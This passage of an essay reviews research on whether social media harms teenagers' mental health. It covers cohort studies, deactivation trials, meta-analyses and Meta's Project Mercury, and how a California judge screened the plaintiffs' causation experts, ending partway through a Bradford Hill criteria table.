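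"The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use," a 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, found that teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative association. This comparison did a lot to persuade people that the panic over teenagers' technology use was overblown.

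*Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* uses the 0.4% figure as evidence about social media, alongside an analysis of 226 studies that found an average correlation of 0.01, practically zero. But that figure, Orben and Przybylski's main result, was about digital technology in general. As Twenge pointed out in her report for the plaintiffs, they had counted watching television, making phone calls and owning a computer. When they looked at hours on social media alone, the correlation with well-being was −0.056, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Twenge cited this as further evidence that heavier users are worse off. But it accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in well-being, so separating out social media did not by itself make the effect large.

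Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2022 with *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health*. They used the same method but separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. They also objected to some of the control variables. For girls, most of their estimates of the association were between about 0.1 and 0.25.

The disagreement over controls matters most, because collecting more data can't settle it. Suppose Instagram keeps girls up late and lack of sleep makes them depressed. If researchers compare only girls who sleep equally well, they will miss that harm. But if some girls sleep badly for other reasons and scroll because they are awake, researchers who ignore sleep will blame Instagram for depression it didn't cause. To decide whether to adjust for sleep, researchers need to know what causes what, which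 is the question they began with. Measuring sleep before the social media use helps, because scrolling this year can't have affected sleep last year.

Newer data support Twenge and Haidt's case for analyzing girls and boys separately. When Cheng and colleagues surveyed 12- and 13-year-olds in Greater Manchester in 2021, the correlation between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression was 0.24 for girls and 0.10 for boys, a difference that a pooled figure would have hidden. Among girls, time on social media statistically accounted for nearly 6% of the variation in symptoms, much more than 0.4%.

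Even a small average effect can matter when it applies to millions of people. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 5% of teenagers score above a clinical cut-off. If every teenager's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, about 6.1% will be above the same cut-off. The United States has roughly 25 million people aged 12 to 17, so the shift would put about 280,000 more of them above it.

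The 6.1% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the calculation assumes that everyone's score rises by the same amount, that the spread of scores doesn't change, and that the bell curve fits even among the most depressed. Real scores often don't fit a bell curve. On the checklist that parents completed in Nagata and colleagues' study, the average depression score at the start was 1.27, with an SD of 2.01. No score could fall below zero, so most children must have been bunched near the bottom, with a long tail of higher scores.

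The calculation also doesn't show whether social media use causes depression. Heavy users might score 0.1 SD higher than light users because unhappy teenagers scroll more. More heavy users would still be above the cut-off, as in the example, but taking away their phones would not bring any of them below it.

The same arithmetic explains how two honest researchers can make one result sound either negligible or alarming. If half of teenagers are heavy users and score 0.1 SD higher on depression than the rest, heavy use accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in scores. But if 5% of light users score above the cut-off, heavy users are about 22% more likely to score above it.

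### Following the same teenagers over time

The more useful long-term studies, like the British one by Orben and colleagues, compare each teenager with his or her own usual level of use and symptoms, rather than just checking whether heavy users are later depressed. They test whether a year of unusually heavy use comes before a year of unusually bad symptoms, or the other way round. This controls for lasting differences between teenagers, but not for changes such as a divorce.

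Nagata and colleagues used this method, as did Cheng and colleagues. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, by Nandita Vijayakumar and colleagues in Melbourne, instead compares heavier users with lighter users who had similar symptoms and circumstances a year before the measured use.

| Study | Sample | Follow-up | Result for later symptoms | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
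| Nagata and colleagues (2025) | 11,876 American children, aged 9 or 10 at the start | Four yearly surveys | Heavier use than usual predicted worse symptoms a year later in two of three intervals (0.07 and 0.09 SD) | Sex, ethnicity, income, parents' education, childhood adversity, parental monitoring, family conflict, study site |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged 12 or 13 at the start | Three yearly surveys | No significant effect: −0.006 SD for girls, −0.034 and −0.001 SD for boys | Age, ethnicity, eligibility for free school meals, special educational needs; girls and boys analysed separately |
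| Vijayakumar and colleagues (2026) | 1,195 pupils in Melbourne, aged 12 to 18 | Symptoms one year after each report of use | 6.3 more per 100 had high depressive symptoms with over two hours' daily use than with under one hour | Sex, country of birth, neighbourhood wealth; earlier symptoms, bullying, parental support, sleep, exercise and social media use |

The American study is the best evidence in the table that use comes before symptoms. Heavier use than usual did not predict later depressive symptoms in the first interval, when the children averaged only seven minutes a day on social media. It did in the next two intervals, and by the end of those the children averaged 73 minutes a day. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use in any interval, which counts against the idea that the children were simply turning to social media because they were unhappy, at least from one year to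 the next.

The order of events still doesn't prove that social media was the cause. Some of the later surveys took place during the pandemic, which could have increased both screen use and unhappiness, and adjusting for a child's background doesn't remove that effect. Parents also rated the symptoms, and parents worried about a child's phone may be quicker to notice a bad mood.

Cheng and colleagues asked the pupils themselves, with a sample more than twice as large, and found no link. Their result for girls is precise enough that, even at the most harmful end of the margin of error, an extra hour a day would predict symptoms only about 0.014 SD worse a year later. They concluded that their findings don't support the widely held view that technology use is a major cause of adolescents' mental health difficulties.

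The two studies also had different results when they compared children with one another. In Manchester, pupils who generally used more social media generally had more symptoms, especially girls, but this was not true in the American study. The American children were younger, which might explain part of the difference. However, the Manchester girls were 12 or 13 at the start, an age at which Orben and colleagues' British survey had linked extra use to lower life satisfaction a year later. If girls of that age are especially sensitive, a study as large as the Manchester one should have detected the effect, unless the measures were too crude or the harm was too brief.

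Social media may cause brief harm. In the first two Manchester surveys, girls who were using social media more than usual also felt worse than usual at the time. If Instagram made a girl miserable for two weeks and she then recovered, yearly surveys would show her misery alongside her heavier use, but no effect a year later. The same pattern would appear if feeling miserable made her scroll more, so yearly surveys can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

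Researchers also interpret the sizes of these estimates differently. Nagata and colleagues call 0.07 a medium effect, following a benchmark based on what comparable psychology studies usually find. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmark but treat anything below 0.10 as probably not meaningful, because barely related variables often correlate that strongly in large studies. By that rule, both American estimates are probably too small to be meaningful, although both were statistically significant. The SDs in these two studies also measure how much children vary around their own usual level, which is less than how much children differ from each other. An effect of 0.09 here is therefore smaller than the 0.1 in the bell-curve example.

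By the Melbourne study's estimate, about 22 in every 100 teenagers would have high depressive symptoms a year later if all of them used social media for less than an hour a day, compared with about 28 if all used it for more than two hours. The estimated difference was larger among girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 to 18.9. There was little difference between under one hour and one to two hours. The overall results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive.

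The Melbourne study adjusted for symptoms a year before the social media use, which makes reverse causation less likely, but a teenager could still have become depressed in between and then turned to social media. The study also compares different teenagers, so lasting differences between them that the researchers didn't measure could bias the results. Almost four in five participants were missing some data, which the researchers filled in with statistical estimates.

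Other long-term studies are just as divided. Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, followed more than 2,300 British pupils. According to Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression*, those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at the start of secondary school were more likely to have symptoms of depression and anxiety two years later. University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on social media and mental health* describes research on more than 3,000 young people in which low to average use at 11 and 14 did not strongly predict mental illness three years later. Both findings could be right if only heavy use is harmful. But *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* also cites an eight-year study in which the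 time teenagers spent on social media didn't predict changes in their own depression.

### Compulsive use and suicidal behaviour

The plaintiffs' case was about compulsive use, but most of these studies measured time. Nagata and colleagues describe a Dutch study from 2016 to 2018 that measured both. Problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later, but the frequency with which teenagers looked at social media or sent messages did not. If other studies find the same pattern, those that found no effect of time may have missed an effect of compulsive use.

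*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (JAMA, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It used data on 4,285 children in the ABCD Study, who were 10 on average at the start. Two, three and four years later, they answered questions about addictive use, which Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* describes as feeling unable to stop, being distressed without the device, or using it to escape problems. The researchers grouped the children by how their answers changed. Nearly a third showed increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from the age of 11.

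After adjustment, compared with children whose addictive use of social media stayed low, those whose addictive use was increasing had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour, and those whose addictive use reached a high peak had 2.39 times the risk. These figures are much larger than any in the studies of time spent. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with suicidal behaviour or the other outcomes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center, where one of the researchers works, said the findings do not support prevention that focuses on total screen time.

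The comparison doesn't fully support that advice, because the researchers measured screen time when the children were about 10 and addictive use when they were roughly 12 to 14. In Nagata and colleagues' analysis of the same project, 9- and 10-year-olds spent only a few minutes a day on social media, so their screen time at that age was mostly spent on other activities. A fair comparison would measure both hours on social media and addictive use at age 13.

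The order of events is also less clear than in the studies of time spent. The researchers needed answers up to the fourth year to decide whether a child's addictive use was increasing, and the data on suicidal behaviour ended that same year. Some children could therefore have become suicidal before their use became compulsive. A suicidal child is likely to say that she uses her phone to escape from problems, which would raise her addiction score.

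The results aren't specific to social media either. Children with highly addictive use of video games showed the largest difference in symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, scoring about 2 points higher on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Losing control of any kind of screen use may be a sign that something is wrong. The study is good evidence that a child who can't stop using her phone needs attention, but weaker evidence that the phone made her ill.

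### How two official reports read the evidence

In May 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, published an advisory called *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. He acknowledged that social media benefits some young people, but said there were ample signs that it could also seriously harm them, and not yet enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe. One of his most quoted figures came from a study of Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, after researchers adjusted for their earlier mental health. Murthy called for better studies, but also for changes to the platforms in the meantime.

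Seven months later, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, released *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (dated 2024). The committee reviewed much of the same research and judged it too weak to show that social media was altering teenagers' health "at the population level". It found that social media could both harm and benefit adolescents, and recommended industry standards for design and better access to company data for researchers.

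Murthy and the committee differed mainly over who should prove what. Murthy treated social media like a new product for children, whose makers should show that it is safe, so weak and conflicting studies were a reason for caution. The committee asked whether anyone had shown that social media was changing the health of young people as a whole, and the same studies were not strong enough to show that. A person could agree with both, since someone who doubts that Instagram explains the national rise in depression might still keep it away from a 12-year-old.

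Both sides in the litigation could find support in these documents. The companies cited the National Academies report against Christakis's opinion that there was a "consensus" about social media addiction and mental health harms. The report is good evidence against a consensus, but much weaker evidence against the plaintiffs' claim of general causation, which could be true even if social media harms only a vulnerable minority.

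Telzer noted in her report for the plaintiffs that the Surgeon General had cited her research. But in *U.S. Adolescents' daily social media use and well-being* (Burnell, Flannery and colleagues, 2025), she and her co-authors called the associations between social media use and well-being "inconclusive" and asked for more rigorous methods and objective measures of use. This means researchers had not settled how the two are correlated, let alone whether one causes the other.

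Better measurement could make the link between social media and depression look stronger or weaker. Random errors in teenagers' estimates of their hours usually make a real effect look smaller, but if depressed teenagers overestimate their hours more than others do, the errors can create a link where none exists. *Ten Myths* cites one study that avoided this problem by recording Facebook use with an app on participants' phones, and that study found no association over time between any measure of use and either loneliness or depression.

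## What happens when people reduce or lose access to social media

If social media makes people unhappy, they should feel better when they give it up. Researchers can test this by deciding at random who gives it up, which removes the main weakness of the surveys.

*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) found that young adults' symptoms of depression fell by 24.8%, and their symptoms of anxiety by 16.1%, after a week off social media. But the study did not use random assignment. People may volunteer for a detox in a bad week, and many would have felt better a week later without it. In a randomised trial, the people who carried on as usual would recover in the same way, so the difference between the groups would show the effect of the detox.

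Even in randomised trials, participants' expectations can affect what they report. Most trials recruit adults and last only a few weeks. They also tend to take one person off a platform while her friends stay on it. She may miss plans and invitations, so these trials could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving. Anyone who quits loses both the posts and design features such as infinite scroll, so the trials can't separate harm caused by the design from harm caused by the content.

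### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In 2018 the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), compared about 1,600 people and found that leaving Facebook improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

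Allcott and Gentzkow then ran a much larger experiment with Meta and researchers at other universities, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. By then the control group had been back on the platform for at least a month.

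Everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, so giving both groups a break was a sensible way to reduce the effect of expectations. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

Leaving Facebook improved people's combined score for the three feelings by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Both effects are small. The Instagram effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51.6th. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

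The Instagram result is also less certain than the Facebook one. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three would look significant by chance even if leaving a platform changed nothing. After they corrected for this, only the Facebook result remained significant. People who left Instagram did not improve significantly on the question about depression alone.

In the result closest to Kaley's situation, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved their score by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for older women or for men of any age. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most, the opposite of what we would expect if young people were more vulnerable to social media in general. Each platform may be hardest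 on the people most involved in it, but the experiment can't establish that.

In the Instagram experiment, participants who let the researchers track their phones used Instagram for about 20 minutes a day less, but spent all of that time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps. If those apps do similar harm, as Kaley's lawyers said of YouTube, the experiment would underestimate the harm from social media as a whole. More sleep is also a less likely explanation for the improvement, since participants were on their phones for about as long as before.

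On a typical day, about 90% of the control group used the platform, compared with 15% to 20% of the people who stood to lose $150 by using it. So most participants could stop when they had a reason to. But they had all said in advance that they would quit for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Someone who can't stop using Instagram is unlikely to sign up, so these results don't show how much a compulsive user would gain by stopping.

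Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check the methods behind most earlier research. They estimated the effect of social media without relying on the experiment, first by comparing different people and then by comparing the same people over time. These estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This is a reason for caution about the long-term studies of teenagers, whether or not they found harm.

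### Time limits that people don't keep

Many smaller trials ask people to cut back instead of quitting. In a widely cited 2018 trial, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked undergraduates to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes each a day for three weeks. The students became less lonely, and those who had started with high depression scores became less depressed. According to *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026), Hunt's group later reported that daily limits of 30 minutes and one hour had similar benefits for the most depressed students.

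Dolan also describes four newer experiments at Carleton University in Canada, in which time limits did not improve mental health. The experiments involved more than 870 young adults, and the researchers published their plans in advance. In three experiments, the researchers asked some participants to spend no more than 30 minutes a day on their top three social apps, and checked this using weekly iPhone screenshots. Participants averaged nearly three hours a day on social media at the start. Those with a limit reduced their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes, and most people exceeded their limits even with daily reminders.

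The Carleton results are good evidence that telling young adults to use social media less does little for them. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if young adults actually spent two hours less on it, because hardly any participants did. Hunt's students had averaged only about an hour a day before they cut back, so a half-hour limit required a much smaller reduction.

Lembke might take the broken limits as a sign of compulsion, since being unable to cut back is one of her criteria. But students may also ignore a limit because they never much wanted to cut back. The researchers couldn't tell from the screenshots which was the case.

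### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. He concluded that the effect was not statistically different from zero. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), Ferguson writes that the jury decisions "are not based in good science".

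Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch responded to the meta-analysis in a three-part After Babel series, *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. They accused Ferguson of five types of error, all pushing the result towards zero. David Stein, who wrote the third part, argued that the result was insignificant only because of such errors in effect sizes, sample sizes and the choice of studies.

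The choice of studies matters because Ferguson had combined experiments that tested different things. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed his data, removing seven studies that had not asked anyone to cut back or quit and separating the remaining trials by length. In trials shorter than a week, people who gave up or reduced social media ended up worse off than those who didn't by 0.175 SD. In trials of a week or longer, they ended up better off by 0.156 SD. An equal mix of the two would average almost exactly zero, which on its own would make it look as if giving up social media has no effect.

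People may plausibly feel worse before they feel better. Lembke's account predicts this, since withdrawal should come before recovery. A teenager who loses touch with her friends for three days may also be miserable without being in withdrawal. But the pattern itself is uncertain. Trial length wasn't randomized, so the longer trials may have differed in other ways, such as having keener volunteers. Thrul and colleagues also chose the cutoff between short and long trials after Ferguson's data were public, which makes a chance result more likely.

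Matthew Jané, who said he knew nothing about the research on social media, examined only the statistics. In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024), he criticised how Rausch and Haidt had reanalysed the trials and, to some extent, Ferguson's original work. In a later post, *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he objected to Stein's division of the trials into subgroups. He also started his own meta-analysis of anxiety and depression, which he intends to update as new trials appear.

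The rival estimates are closer together than the tone of the argument suggests, and neither side defends a large average effect. In *Researchers agree on a solid consensus*, Males lists the estimates as below 0.08 standard deviations for Ferguson, below 0.09 for Jané, and at most 0.20 for Rausch, Haidt and Stein. Males, who sides with Ferguson, calls even 0.20 trivial. That goes too far, because a small average shift can push many more people over a clinical cut-off.

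Newer meta-analyses have found benefits. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined randomised trials of limiting or quitting social media. There were 32 of them, with 5,544 participants, and restriction improved well-being by a small amount that varied considerably between trials, according to Yaraloop's *What Happens When You Actually Quit Social Media?*

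*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) had stricter criteria and included only the ten trials that measured depression before and after. Depression improved by 0.25 SD, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.41. Results did not differ significantly between longer and shorter trials, which does not support Thrul's pattern, but ten trials are too few to rule it out.

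May's estimate is about four times the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 election experiment and six times the effect of leaving Instagram. Small samples are probably part of the reason. The ten trials had 1,491 participants in total, fewer than Allcott's first Facebook experiment had on its own. Results from small trials vary widely. Among the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140. If researchers are quicker to publish striking results, the average will be too high. May and colleagues tested for this bias and lowered their estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25, but with ten trials such a test can miss it.

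Expectations may also inflate the results of the smaller trials. Their control groups typically keep using social media as usual, so only the people who cut back have a reason to expect an improvement. A typical user therefore can't count on a benefit of 0.25 SD.

### Trials with teenagers

The average participant was 23 in the larger of these two meta-analyses and 24 in the other, older than Kaley was even at the verdict.

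Some trials enrolled only young people who were already distressed. In *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 220 distressed young people either to cut back on social media or to continue as usual, and all three problems in the title eased among those who cut back. Gary Goldfield, one of the plaintiffs' experts, co-wrote a 2023 paper reporting that distressed young people who used social media less felt better about their appearance and weight. Those outcomes are closer to the body image problems Kaley described than what most trials measured. Because these trials included only distressed people, they can't show whether distressed people benefit more than others.

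*Innovations in Practice* describes a British pilot trial of 82 adolescents aged 13 to 18. Researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to give up both smartphones and social media for 21 days, half of them with a basic "brick" phone as a substitute. The other 30 carried on as usual. After three weeks, one or both of the groups without smartphones had slept longer and had less stress and fewer depressive symptoms than the control group. The researchers call these improvements tentative, and the improvements had disappeared two months later.

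A benefit that disappears once teenagers get their phones back could mean that the phones were doing harm, or that the novelty of taking part had lifted their mood. The teenagers gave up their smartphones completely, losing games, group chats and internet access in bed as well as Instagram, so we can't tell from the trial which of these mattered.

The British government also tested social media restrictions with 13- to 17-year-olds in a one-month trial in May 2026. Researchers carried out 309 interviews with teenagers and their parents before the trial for *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), a report for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, and some deleted the apps. Teenagers often said they slept better, especially with the night-time curfew. Many were irritable in the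 first week and calmer afterwards, which resembles the pattern in Thrul's reanalysis.

The department warns against treating these reports as evidence of cause and effect. Families' preferences influenced which restriction they followed, some switched restrictions, and nobody independently checked how much the teenagers used their phones. The interviews are more useful for showing what individual trials miss. Several teenagers felt cut off from their friends, particularly because those friends were still online, and many said restrictions would be fairer if they applied to everyone.

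Amy Orben is running the IRL ("in real life") Trial with Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford research programme. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the entry in a public register of trials, sets out a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools in Bradford. The researchers will randomise whole year groups, so that most of a pupil's classmates face the same restriction. In half of the year groups, an app will limit pupils to an hour of social media a day and block it between 9pm and 7am. Pupils in the other half will install the same app, but it will only record their use.

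The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks, and the researchers will also measure depression and well-being. Results are not out yet. According to the register, recruitment starts in September 2026 and the trial ends in May 2027. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* calls it the world's first major trial of reducing social media use among adolescents.

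The trial's results will be less precise than one might expect from 4,500 pupils. Pupils in the same year group share teachers, exams and quarrels, so their moods tend to rise and fall together, and there will be only 30 to 36 year groups to compare. The trial also can't be blinded, because pupils will know whether the app is locking them out. It could detect a change in anxiety over six weeks, but that is much too short to measure the effects of several years of heavy use on children.

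### When a whole college or country changes

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, creating a natural experiment, in which events divide people into groups almost as well as a researcher could. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to Allcott and colleagues.

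The comparison depends on the assumption that students at both sets of colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook. If the colleges that got Facebook early were also becoming more stressful for some other reason, the estimated effect of Facebook would wrongly include the effect of that stress. A college that had always been unhappier than another would not distort the result, because the researchers compared changes.

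This study avoids two weaknesses of the deactivation trials. Facebook reached whole campuses at once, so the estimate includes any effect on students whose friends had joined. Students in 2004 also had not spent years reading that social media was bad for them, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result. But the study has limited relevance to Kaley's case. Facebook had no news feed in those years, so an endless feed can't have caused the harm. If social comparison caused it, Kaley's lawyers would have had a harder time blaming the features in her lawsuit.

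Australia created a natural experiment in December 2025, when it began requiring major platforms to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A year later, Australian research still mostly describes who used social media and how they felt, and doesn't show whether the restrictions improved anyone's mental health. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, for example, surveyed 365 adolescents who were nearly 13 on average. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but children who start early may differ from their classmates in many other ways. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions on access.

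A national ban is harder to evaluate than Facebook's gradual spread, because it reaches every child under 16 on the same day. Researchers can compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the two groups are friends with each other, and many 15-year-olds may keep using their accounts despite the ban. They can also check whether mental health departs from its earlier trend. Britain's prime minister announced a ban for under-16s in June 2026, and researchers there plan to study its effects using two decades of data, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026). Long records will help them avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect of the ban.

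### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that the company started Project Mercury in 2019 to examine how its apps affected political polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. The findings became public in November 2025 through a brief that school districts had filed in the parallel federal litigation.

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted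 the results. One employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

The school districts also allege that Meta never published the results and lied to Congress about what it knew, according to a passage quoted by LegalReader. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

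If the flaw was the media narrative, Meta's objection was reasonable, because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But nearly every deactivation trial has this problem, and researchers can reduce it with better design. In autumn 2020, Meta took part in a study by Allcott and colleagues that did so by giving the control group a week off too. Leaving Facebook still improved people's mood.

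That makes the direction of the Project Mercury result more believable, but the passages from the filing don't include its size. The fall in depression could be a trivial 0.02 SD or a meaningful 0.4 SD. The project was also about Facebook, which Kaley did not blame for her illness. It is mainly useful to the plaintiffs as evidence of what Meta knew.

### Feeling better and finding the cause

If a small drop in mood counts as harm, the experiments are good evidence against the companies' position that nobody has proved platforms can cause it. The large deactivation trial randomly assigned people to keep or leave Facebook, so the difference between the groups can't be explained by unhappy people choosing to use it more. The study of Facebook's spread through colleges relies on different assumptions and had a similar result.

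The average effect on adults is probably closer to 0.05 SD than to 0.25 SD, because the largest trial, which also did the most to control expectations, produced some of the smallest estimates. Young women may gain more from leaving Instagram. There is almost no experimental evidence on children under 13, and Kaley started using both platforms before that age.

Even a large improvement in these trials would not show that social media had made anyone ill. A depressed teenager may feel better without Instagram because it was adding to her distress, even if something else caused her depression. A company can be legally liable for worsening an existing illness, but the size of its contribution then matters, and a few weeks of better mood is a poor measure of that.

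A six-week trial that finds no benefit from quitting social media doesn't rule out that social media caused harm, because the harm can persist after people quit. Smokers' lungs, for example, don't fully recover when they stop smoking. Similarly, if years of comparing herself with other girls on Instagram gave a teenager an eating disorder, she might still have it long after deleting the app.

To find out whether years of social media use can cause an illness, researchers would have to start with children who don't yet have accounts, randomly choose some to wait until 16 to open one, and follow them all into adulthood.

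## How the judge decided which scientific opinions the jury could hear

Nobody has run that experiment, so the plaintiffs' experts had to infer from weaker evidence that social media causes mental illness. The companies said the inference was too unreliable for a jury to hear, and asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* (2025) reported from the 17 September 2025 hearing that the companies' lawyers said losing these experts could end hundreds of plaintiffs' cases. Kuhl suggested that plaintiffs might be able to prove harm without them.

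Five days later, Judge Kuhl ruled that 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts could testify, as Bronstad reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). In her 87-page ruling, she did not decide whether the experts were right.

### What California requires of an expert

California judges screen experts under the Sargon standard, named after a 2012 state supreme court case. A judge must exclude an opinion if it is speculative, if it rests on a kind of material that experts can't reasonably rely on, or if the material the expert relies on doesn't support their reasons. Experts must also be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work.

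The judge examines how an expert reached a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is correct. The Los Angeles Superior Court's ruling quoted the state supreme court, which said that a trial court "does not resolve scientific controversies". A judge must therefore let an expert testify if her reasoning is sound, even if most of her colleagues reject her opinion or the judge thinks it is probably wrong.

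Kuhl relied most on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 appeal decision. A railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust on the job developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after he retired, and died in 2014. His son's expert, Dr Salmon, estimated that such exposure causes between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exhaust had more likely than not contributed to the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded Salmon's testimony because no study linked diesel exhaust to that cancer.

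The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that an expert may infer a cause even if no published study has stated that conclusion, because otherwise the first victims of a new hazard would always lose their cases. Epidemiologists find associations, and someone must then judge whether they are causal. Salmon could make that judgment even though the International Agency for Research on Cancer had not.

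His estimate works out at three or four extra cancers per 1,000 workers, when about 400 in every 1,000 American men get cancer at some point anyway. A sceptic could fairly ask how he got from that estimate to "more likely than not", but under *Garner* that question should be raised in front of the jury.

The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases*, a 2023 decision in which an expert blamed heart failure on saxagliptin, an ingredient in two diabetes drugs. He relied on a randomised trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, but the researchers had tested several outcomes and warned that this one might be a false positive.

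The expert admitted that the result could have been due to chance, yet concluded from that trial alone that the drug causes heart failure. He left out studies of patients that found no link, and used animal studies that he conceded he wasn't qualified to analyse. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the appeal court agreed.

Social media researchers can't run a blinded trial like that one, so in one respect the *Onglyza* expert had better evidence than any of Kaley's experts. He lost because of how he used it. Kuhl saw no conflict between the two decisions. The social media experts had more in common with Salmon than with the *Onglyza* expert. They drew on many imperfect studies of different kinds, and several discussed research that went against their conclusions.

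### The nine Bradford Hill criteria

Three of the experts, Gary Goldfield, Ramin Mojtabai and Jean Twenge, based their opinions partly on the Bradford Hill criteria. Austin Bradford Hill, a British epidemiologist who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, published them in 1965 as nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. Lembke went through them in *Applying The Bradford Hill Criteria To Social Media Use*, written for Jonathan Haidt's newsletter with examples from Zach Rausch. The table applies them to social media and teenage depression.

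| Criterion | Evidence that counts in favour | The plaintiffs' case | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large difference in risk | The heaviest users have two or three times the risk of depression in some studies | Most estimates are much smaller |
| Consistency | Different researchers find the same link in different places | Heavier users are more depressed in many countries | Studies that follow the same teenagers over time disagree |
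| Specificity | The exposure goes with one disease, which has few other causes | No other explanation fits the rise in depression as well | Depression has many causes, and the experts blame social media for many disorders |
| Temporality | The exposure comes before the disease | Heavier use comes before worse symptoms in some long-term studies | Depression starts slowly, so its early stages may come before the heavy use |
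| Dose-response | More exposure goes with more disease | Risk rises with hours of daily use | It would also rise if sadder teenagers scrolled more |
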